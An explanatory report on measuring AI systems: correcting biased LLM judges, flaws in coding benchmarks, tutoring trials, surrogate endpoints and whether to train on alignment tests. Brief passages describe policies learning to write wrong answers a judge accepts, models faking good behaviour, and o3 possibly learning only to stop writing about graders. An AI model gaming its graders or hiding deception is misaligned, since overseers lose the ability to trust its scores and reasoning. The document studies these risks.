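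Suppose the developers train the assistant against this judge, and it learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the false-positive rate rises to 50%, a pass rate of 60% means that only (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 25%, of the answers are right. A developer using the old error rates would still report 50%. The trusted labels therefore have to cover outputs from the policy under test. People's error rates can change in the same way, as Wen and colleagues found when training made wrong answers more convincing.

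*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this problem *transport failure*. The questions can stay the same, but a new policy writes different kinds of answers, so the same grade no longer means the same thing. The paper proposes testing for this by comparing trusted labels with calibrated grades for each new policy. If the average difference isn't zero, the developer should recalibrate the judge or decline to state an absolute score.

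A judge's error rates can differ a great deal between the models it grades, even when no model has been trained against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had two judges grade two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The table gives *Youden's J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

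| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges did much worse on Gemma's biology answers than on Qwen's, so family preference can't be the main reason for the gap. When Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, one biology estimate was confidently negative even though the true difference was positive.

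The formula divides by J, so a mistake in the assumed rates has a larger effect when J is small. If half the answers are right and the assumed false-positive rate is off by 5 percentage points, the estimate is off by about 4 points when J is 0.6 and about 25 when J is 0.1. Fiedler recommends reporting J for both models, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. That requires labels for every model, so reuse saves much less labeling than it was supposed to.

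It is also hard to correct a judge's estimate of how often a rare event occurs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In a labelled sample, the classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If such a classifier matched 5% of all pairs, the formula would put the true share at 2.2%. But with only 3 errors in 94 pairs, the false-positive rate could be as high as 9%, and then every match could be a false alarm. A health service that uses a judge to count dangerous doses would have the same problem.

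### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average directly, without estimating error rates:

estimate = judge's mean over many outputs + mean of (human − judge) over the labelled outputs

Suppose the judge's mean is 0.80 over 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge averages 0.79 and the pharmacists 0.64. The judge is too generous by 0.15 on the labelled answers, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. Its standard error is:

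√(variance of the human-minus-judge differences / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

Here n is the number of labelled outputs and N is the number that only the judge has graded. Suppose the judge passed 36 answers that the pharmacists failed, and failed 6 that they passed. The variance of the differences is then 0.1875, and the variance of the judge's scores is 0.16. The standard error is √(0.1875/200 + 0.16/10,000), or 0.031. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 labels, so grading a million more answers with the judge would barely change it.

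The table applies several methods to the same data.

| Method | Estimated share of right answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.80 | ±0.008 |
| Pharmacists alone | 0.64 | ±0.067 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.66 | ±0.103 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.65 | ±0.061 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.65 | ±0.056 |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin, but its estimate is the only one that is badly wrong. The error-rate correction is less precise than ignoring the judge, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and makes no use of the 64% pass rate the pharmacists found in a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found the correction less efficient than tuned prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction anyway because it can work even when the labelled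 sample has an unrepresentative mix of right and wrong answers. If the pharmacists had deliberately reviewed suspicious answers, prediction-powered inference would be biased, but the error-rate correction would still work, provided the judge's error rates depended only on whether an answer was right.

The tuned version multiplies all the judge's scores by a weight λ. When λ is 0 the judge has no influence, and when λ is 1 the result is the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the tuning and chooses λ from the data to minimise the estimate's variance. It reports that the result is essentially never worse than using the labels alone or giving the judge full weight. In the example, the best λ is about 0.62.

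The method makes no assumption about how the judge works, but it requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers in question and the judge to be independent of the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses data on house prices to show what happens when these conditions fail. Reusing the predictor's training data made the confidence intervals too narrow. When the chance that a label was missing depended on its value, every method was biased, including the one that ignored the predictions. The health service could face the same bias if it collected doses by telephone and families whose child had been hospitalised were less likely to answer.

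Using the same labels to choose a policy and to score it can also inflate the score. Suppose the developers compare 20 equally good versions of the assistant, each with the tuned margin above and independent errors. The one that looks best will appear about 5 points better than it is. The developers need fresh labels for that version before they report its score.

### The factor-of-two limit

The number of labels a judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with unlimited judge verdicts, tuned prediction-powered inference needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the human labels needed without a judge. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method that uses the same random samples can do better. In the pharmacists' example, ρ² is about 0.29, so 10,000 verdicts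 from the judge help as much as roughly 78 more from the pharmacists.

Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Correcting the judge can then save at most half of the trusted labels.

For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The number of trusted labels saved depends on which 100 answers the judge misgrades.

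| Right answers the judge fails | Wrong answers the judge passes | Share of labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 44% |
| 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% |

In the first row, the judge catches every wrong answer, but half the answers it rejects are right. In the last row, it accepts every answer, so it is 90% accurate but its verdicts don't show which answers are wrong. A good model makes few errors, and a judge that makes at least as many can't locate them well. If the judge errs as in the first row, the saving in trusted labels approaches 50% as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

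This matters most at the frontier, because a newly released model may be better than any model available to judge it. Trusted labels also cost most there, since only experts can check the answers. Without correction, the judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, of which 80 are right. Two newer models get the same 80 right, and of the other 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 10. The first agrees with the judge on 95 questions and the second on 90, so the judge ranks the better model lower.

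A judge that usually agrees with experts can still score a model too high or too low. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can be off by as much as 15 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, its raw scores reliably rank two models only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points.

In experiments on a general knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, the judge could replace fewer than half of the trusted labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge, including crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they are rating.

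The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task, as it was for Smyth and colleagues' judge, which had a list of unopened files. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle save up to three quarters of the labels. Judging medical advice often requires knowing the right dose, so it may be no easier than giving the advice.

### Buying precision with assumptions

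A method can beat the limit if it has information beyond the labels and the judge's verdicts, or if it accepts some bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that the labelled answers make 75% probable. Under that restriction, their method looks for the combination of true share, true-positive rate and false-positive rate that makes all the observed verdicts most probable.

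Their theory covers the simpler case where the developer fixes the error rates at single values. If those values were exactly right, the pharmacists' margin of 0.067 would shrink to about 0.017, because the judge's 10,000 verdicts would then count for far more. If the assumed false-positive rate were 5 points off, the estimate would be about 4 points off, and more verdicts from the judge would not reduce that error.

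With ranges estimated from data, the gains were smaller. Shen and colleagues estimated how often one model misclassified toxic comments and how often another gave unsafe responses. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. Splitting the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, lowered the squared error by up to about 30%. The judges were much larger than the models they graded, so these were not tests at the frontier. The ranges also came from the same labels as the estimate, and the proofs don't cover this reuse.

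Choosing carefully which outputs people label can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human scores. It draws 20 random subsets and measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels. The method assumes that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people, which may not hold if the models share mistakes that people don't make.

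Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, use no trusted labels. They measure how much a judge's scores move when an irrelevant feature changes, such as an answer's formatting, then shrink the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that a change of the measured kind will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. On a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries, with a failure probability of 1%, four judges' new scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

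This guarantee concerns stability, not accuracy. A judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy the guarantee perfectly, as would one that approved the same wrong dose in any format. The guarantee covers one fixed set of answers and the kinds of change that the researchers measured, plus any others with no larger effect. The theorem limits how much noise can be added but doesn't require a minimum, so the stability comes from the shrinking.

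### When removing bias removes quality

Many developers correct a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without collecting any trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't support such a correction. In the usual model, an answer's apparent quality is its true quality plus a bonus c for being elaborate. An elaborate answer with a quality of 2 and a bonus of 1 produces the same verdicts as one with a quality of 3 and no bonus. The 48 sets of real judge verdicts in the paper contained no information about c, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold.

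The correction therefore depends on the assumption that better answers are no more elaborate than worse ones. Xu and colleagues built test sets where this was true, and the correction helped five inexpensive judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. It also worsened results on Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, but this is weaker evidence of lost quality because the reference rankings came from GPT-4, which itself tends to rank detailed answers higher.

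One remedy is to have the judge compare a short and an elaborate version of the same content. Any consistent preference between them must be bias, so the comparisons reveal c. The other is to use a few trusted comparisons as a test, and apply the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in 60 sets of answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. But with 40 trusted comparisons, the correction passed in only 59% of the cases where it would have helped.

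Developers can also tell the judge to ignore a feature. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tried this with citations, which strongly influence judges. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with added citations 85.8% of the time. Strict instructions removed this preference, and the judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time.

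The loss appeared in subtler cases. In 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but only one had citations, and that one omitted or weakened a step in its support. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. When the instructions told judges to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%; the rest were ties. Under the strictest instructions, which the researchers intended as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time.

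Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all these distinctions by splitting the job into two model calls. The first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and support, without the citation formatting, and the second compared the records. The judges then chose the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time, but the method cost more than five times as much. The success came partly from the first call, which did some of the judging by noting any missing support.

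### Errors that calibration leaves in place

A correction to an average doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Subtracting 0.15 from every grade leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so a policy trained on the corrected grades would learn to exploit the same errors as one trained on the raw grades. The health service could still use the judge in training and use the pharmacists' labels to track the true share of right answers. It would need new labels after each round of training, because how much the judge overgrades may have changed.

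Errors in the labels also carry over into the results of every label-based method. Lee and colleagues say they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. Suppose the pharmacists were rushed, and passed 95% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones. Their average of 0.64 would then mean that about 52% of the answers were right. Prediction-powered inference would still give 0.65 with a margin of 0.06, and collecting more labels from the same pharmacists would only narrow the margin around the wrong figure. To discover the mistake, the service would have to check some of the pharmacists' verdicts against something more reliable, such as a slower review by several people or a record of the dose the child received.

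## Measures of the outcome itself

A record of the dose each child received would answer directly what judges' grades and pharmacists' verdicts only estimate. It would be an *independent measure* of the assistant's success if it passed three tests:

- It records something the principal values.
- Nobody used it to train the system or to choose between versions.
- Its errors are unrelated to those of the learned objective.

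A measure that nobody trained on can still fail if it shares errors with the judge used in training. Suppose the judge passes one wrong answer in ten, and so does a separate check. Training against the judge leaves the assistant with only the kinds of wrong answer that the judge passes. The check still catches nine in ten of these if its errors are unrelated to the judge's, but none if both pass the same wrong answers.

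### Final-state checks and formal proofs

If an agent reports that it has booked a child's vaccination, a short program can check whether the clinic's calendar contains the appointment. This *final-state check* takes almost no effort to repeat, and a persuasive report can't influence it. But it establishes only that the programmer's condition holds, so it could pass even if the appointment is for the wrong child or the agent deleted another family's appointment to make room.

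A formal proof has the same limit, although it covers every case instead of the few someone tried. Suppose developers prove that a calculator never recommends a single dose above 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram of the weight entered. A calculator that always recommended nothing would also satisfy this condition. If a parent enters 22 for a child who weighs 22 pounds (10 kg), the calculator can recommend 330 mg when the maximum should be 150 mg, and the proof is still valid. Training against a sound proof checker won't produce false proofs, but it can produce programs that exploit whatever the condition leaves out. Proofs also require somebody to state the goal precisely, which nobody can do for "a reassuring answer".

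Software tests are the most closely studied final-state checks. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, has 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests then check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works.

These tests can understate success. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description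 didn't mention, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out.

OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved. Faulty tests could therefore account for most of the remaining failures.

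The benchmark also overstated success, because models had trained on some of the solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of particular problems or repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled that a later release of the software had added the parameter that the hidden tests required. Nobody knows how large either error is overall, so a developer can't correct the score for them.

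OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that incomplete repairs pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so through weak tests, good guesses or memory, and the score doesn't show which.

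### What an expert would accept

Even a fair test measures only part of what a software project needs. The project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether others can understand the code and whether it will cause trouble later.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes to SWE-bench Verified problems, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the same models' pass rate on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes only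 had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff were the reviewers. The newer study is stronger, but its models date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The study therefore shows that passing tests is not the same as earning acceptance, but not how often current models earn it.

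METR's maintainers also reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests, and found only one problem in 27 where the tests had rejected a change that deserved acceptance. This rate is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI chose hard problems and asked whether a correct repair *could* fail, while METR asked whether particular repairs were good enough. A repair that failed an unfair test could also be wrong, and METR would then not count it as wrongly rejected. One in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

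Expert review is expensive, so Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers write down their standards once so that a program could apply them repeatedly. The authors work at Cognition, a company that builds coding agents. The work involved more than 20 maintainers and took over 40 hours per task, or more than 6,000 hours for the original 150 tasks. A solution scores 0 if it fails any criterion that would stop a merge. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

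Ordinary tests check whether the new code works. The program also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, and checks that the agent changed only what it needed to. A language model grades qualities such as readability. To find loopholes, the maintainers checked whether deliberately bad solutions could pass and whether good but unusual ones could fail.

One task asked for a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of long warnings and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. The solution failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of each long warning.

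Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standards in October, for example by requiring an agent to fix every instance of a fault when the prompt mentions only one. The table compares four models' scores. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, made by further training Kimi K3.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
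| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The stricter standards can't explain the whole drop, because the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge that share of its solutions, since a solution that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style.

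Maintainers don't read each submission, so the score only predicts whether they would accept it. When a language model applies the criteria, it may make some of the same errors as the judges that developers use to train coding agents. Past acceptance is also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and one audit found a security hole in a merged version.

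### Trials of AI tutors

A maintainer's approval is still a forecast of whether the code will be useful. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, leading models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. Researchers measure effects like this with *randomised trials*, in which chance decides who gets the system, so that the groups differ only by luck at the start.

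Several trials published in 2026 applied this method to AI tutors and measured how much students learned instead of how good the tutors' answers were. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain in Sierra Leone. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a loss at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
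|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in 12 junior secondary schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| What chance assigned | 48 mathematics classrooms | 30 instructors |
| AI tutor | Gemini, in half of the mathematics lessons for eight weeks | A study assistant based on GPT-4o, available on the course website for a semester |
| Measure of learning | Mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | −0.37 among sections of the same course |

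A student at the 50th percentile would rise to about the 60th with a gain of 0.26 standard deviations and fall to about the 36th with a loss of 0.37.

The test in Sierra Leone nearly meets all three criteria for independence. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside firm wrote the questions and scored the answers without knowing which students had used Gemini. The team filed its plan in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, which lists 1,637 observations at the final test, about 93% of the number enrolled. The main weakness is that the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also doesn't isolate Gemini's contribution, because the students who used it worked in pairs on shared devices in lessons their teachers had planned around it, while the other classrooms continued as usual.

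Stronger students benefited more from the tutor. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of initial skill, so a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Measures of the tutor's messages don't capture this difference. The tutor did very well on those measures, with 97.4% of messages in its conversations on topic and solutions given away in only 2.1% of Gemini's own messages.

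The Maryland result is much harder to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant even once. If it affected nobody else, an average loss of 0.37 standard deviations would mean a loss of about 2.5 per user, which is not believable. For Sierra Leone, where 69% of students reached the planned 12 hours, the same calculation gives a plausible gain of 0.37 for those students, close to the 0.38 that the team reports.

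The trial is poor evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning. Having the assistant might have changed how instructors taught, or students' grades might have differed for reasons unrelated to it. With only thirty instructors, chance differences in teaching and grading matter, and the estimate across all courses, −0.29, was not significant at the usual 5% level. Course grades are also a weaker measure than an outside test because instructors usually assign them. However, students with access took part less in online course activities, by 0.90 standard deviations, which could be a real warning sign.

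Better exams remove some of these doubts. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) relied mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students couldn't have an AI do the work, and found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI tutors with human ones, never gave the tutors the final test and told the AI tutors not to speculate about its contents. Otherwise a tutor could have raised scores by coaching students on the questions.

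Outcome trials are slow by the standards of AI development. The lessons in Sierra Leone ended in December 2025, and the report is dated May 2026. Google replaced the underlying model during the trial. Trials of this size also miss rare harms. If 900 people use a system and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

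Medical researchers have long looked for ways to avoid waiting for the outcome. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier or cheaper measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is safe. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's entire effect on it:

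P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome.

Suppose the health service uses a pharmacist's approval of an answer as a surrogate for whether the child gets the right dose. A new version of the assistant writes longer answers, which pharmacists like but parents sometimes misread.

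| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | 80% | 90% |
| Right dose after an approved answer | 95% | 80% |
| Right dose after a rejected answer | 20% | 20% |
| Right dose overall | 80% | 74% |

Approval rises by 10 points while the outcome falls by 6. Approval predicts the right dose for both versions, but it fails Prentice's criterion because an approved answer from the new version is less likely to give the right dose than an approved answer from the old one.

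The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known medical example. Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. The CAST researchers first gave patients the drugs and kept those whose irregular heartbeats subsided. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or receive a placebo.

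Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had reduced the surrogate, the count of irregular heartbeats, as doctors wanted. But they apparently also provoked fatal heart rhythms, an effect the count didn't capture.

A learned reward is also a surrogate, and each round of training produces a new treatment, selected because it raises that surrogate. Rechecking Prentice's criterion each time requires a study that measures both approval and doses, which is the kind of study the surrogate was meant to replace.

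### How selection uses up a measure

A good measure can lose its independence even if no system trains on it. If developers test each change to the assistant on the same 500 cases and keep the change if the score rises, each decision lets a little information about those cases into the design.

A standard argument limits the damage. After k yes-or-no decisions, the developers can have arrived at no more than 2^k different systems. If the cases are a random sample, then with 95% confidence the final score exceeds the true one by at most:

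√((k × ln 2 + 3) / (2 × number of cases))

For 500 cases, the limit on the error is about 5 percentage points if the developers have made no earlier decisions with them, and about 19 points if they have made 50 such decisions. These limits are for the worst case, so the actual error is usually much smaller, but the developers can't tell how small without new cases.

Testing on new cases removes this error but not any bias in the measure itself. If a pharmacist grading the answers rates confident ones too highly, for example, 50 rounds of selection will have favoured confident answers.

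Cognition faces both risks because it built FrontierCode and also uses it to advertise its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 beat Kimi K3, the model it started from, by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1. If Cognition had fitted SWE-2 to that benchmark, the lead should shrink on other tasks, but it was 6.2 points on the new tasks of FrontierCode 2.0 and 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, another coding benchmark. These results are evidence against overfitting to the particular tasks in version 1.1, but weaker evidence against biases that all three benchmarks might share.

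### Whether to train on an alignment test

Training a system on a measure makes the measure unreliable much faster than using it for selection does, because every update pushes the system towards whatever the measure rewards. Developers may accept that loss of reliability if training makes the system better. Researchers disagree about when this is worthwhile for alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

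Suppose a developer trains models until one passes such a test. The chance that the passing model is aligned depends on what share of the developer's models are aligned and how often misaligned ones pass. The table compares keeping the test out of training with two possible results of training on it.

| | Test held back | Trained on the test, small benefit | Trained on the test, large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
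| Models that are aligned | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Aligned models that pass | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Misaligned models that pass | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| All models that pass | 27% | 92.5% | 94% |
| Passing models that are aligned | 70% | 51% | 81% |

Training on the test nearly destroys the test's ability to tell the two kinds of model apart, but still gives the best result in the last column because so many more models are aligned in the first place. With these pass rates, training on the test is better whenever it raises the share of aligned models above about 69%.

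Those in favour of training add that developers already train on stand-ins for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion that an answer is honest, so the only choice is which stand-ins to use. Holding a test back is also expensive. In the example, the developer has to train almost four models on average to get one that passes, and few developers could afford to discard several frontier models. A capable model might also learn to pass a test it was never trained on, so holding the test back might preserve less than it seems to. Training early, before a model can fake good behaviour, might instil lasting good behaviour.

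Opponents point out that the developer can't tell which column applies. The pass rate is 92.5% if training brought a small benefit and 94% if it brought a large one. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty with o3, whose safety training might only have taught it to stop writing about graders. Opponents also worry that if developers train against a model's written reasoning to fix everyday faults, they may gradually lose the ability to use it to detect deliberate deception.

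Holding the test back also has a weakness, because the 70% figure depends on each new model having an independent 20% chance of being aligned. If every attempt uses nearly the same method, and that method always produces misaligned models, then repeating it until a model passes the test only finds one of the 10% of misaligned models that pass.

Developers can compromise by training on some tests and reserving others, but this works only if models that learn to fool the first group don't also fool the second. Researchers could measure this by taking a model with a known fault, training it against one method of detecting the fault, and counting how often other methods still catch the fault when it occurs. If the other methods keep working, the developer can reasonably train on one of them. Training on the last remaining test is much harder to justify, because the developer would have no way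 to find out whether the training had been worthwhile.
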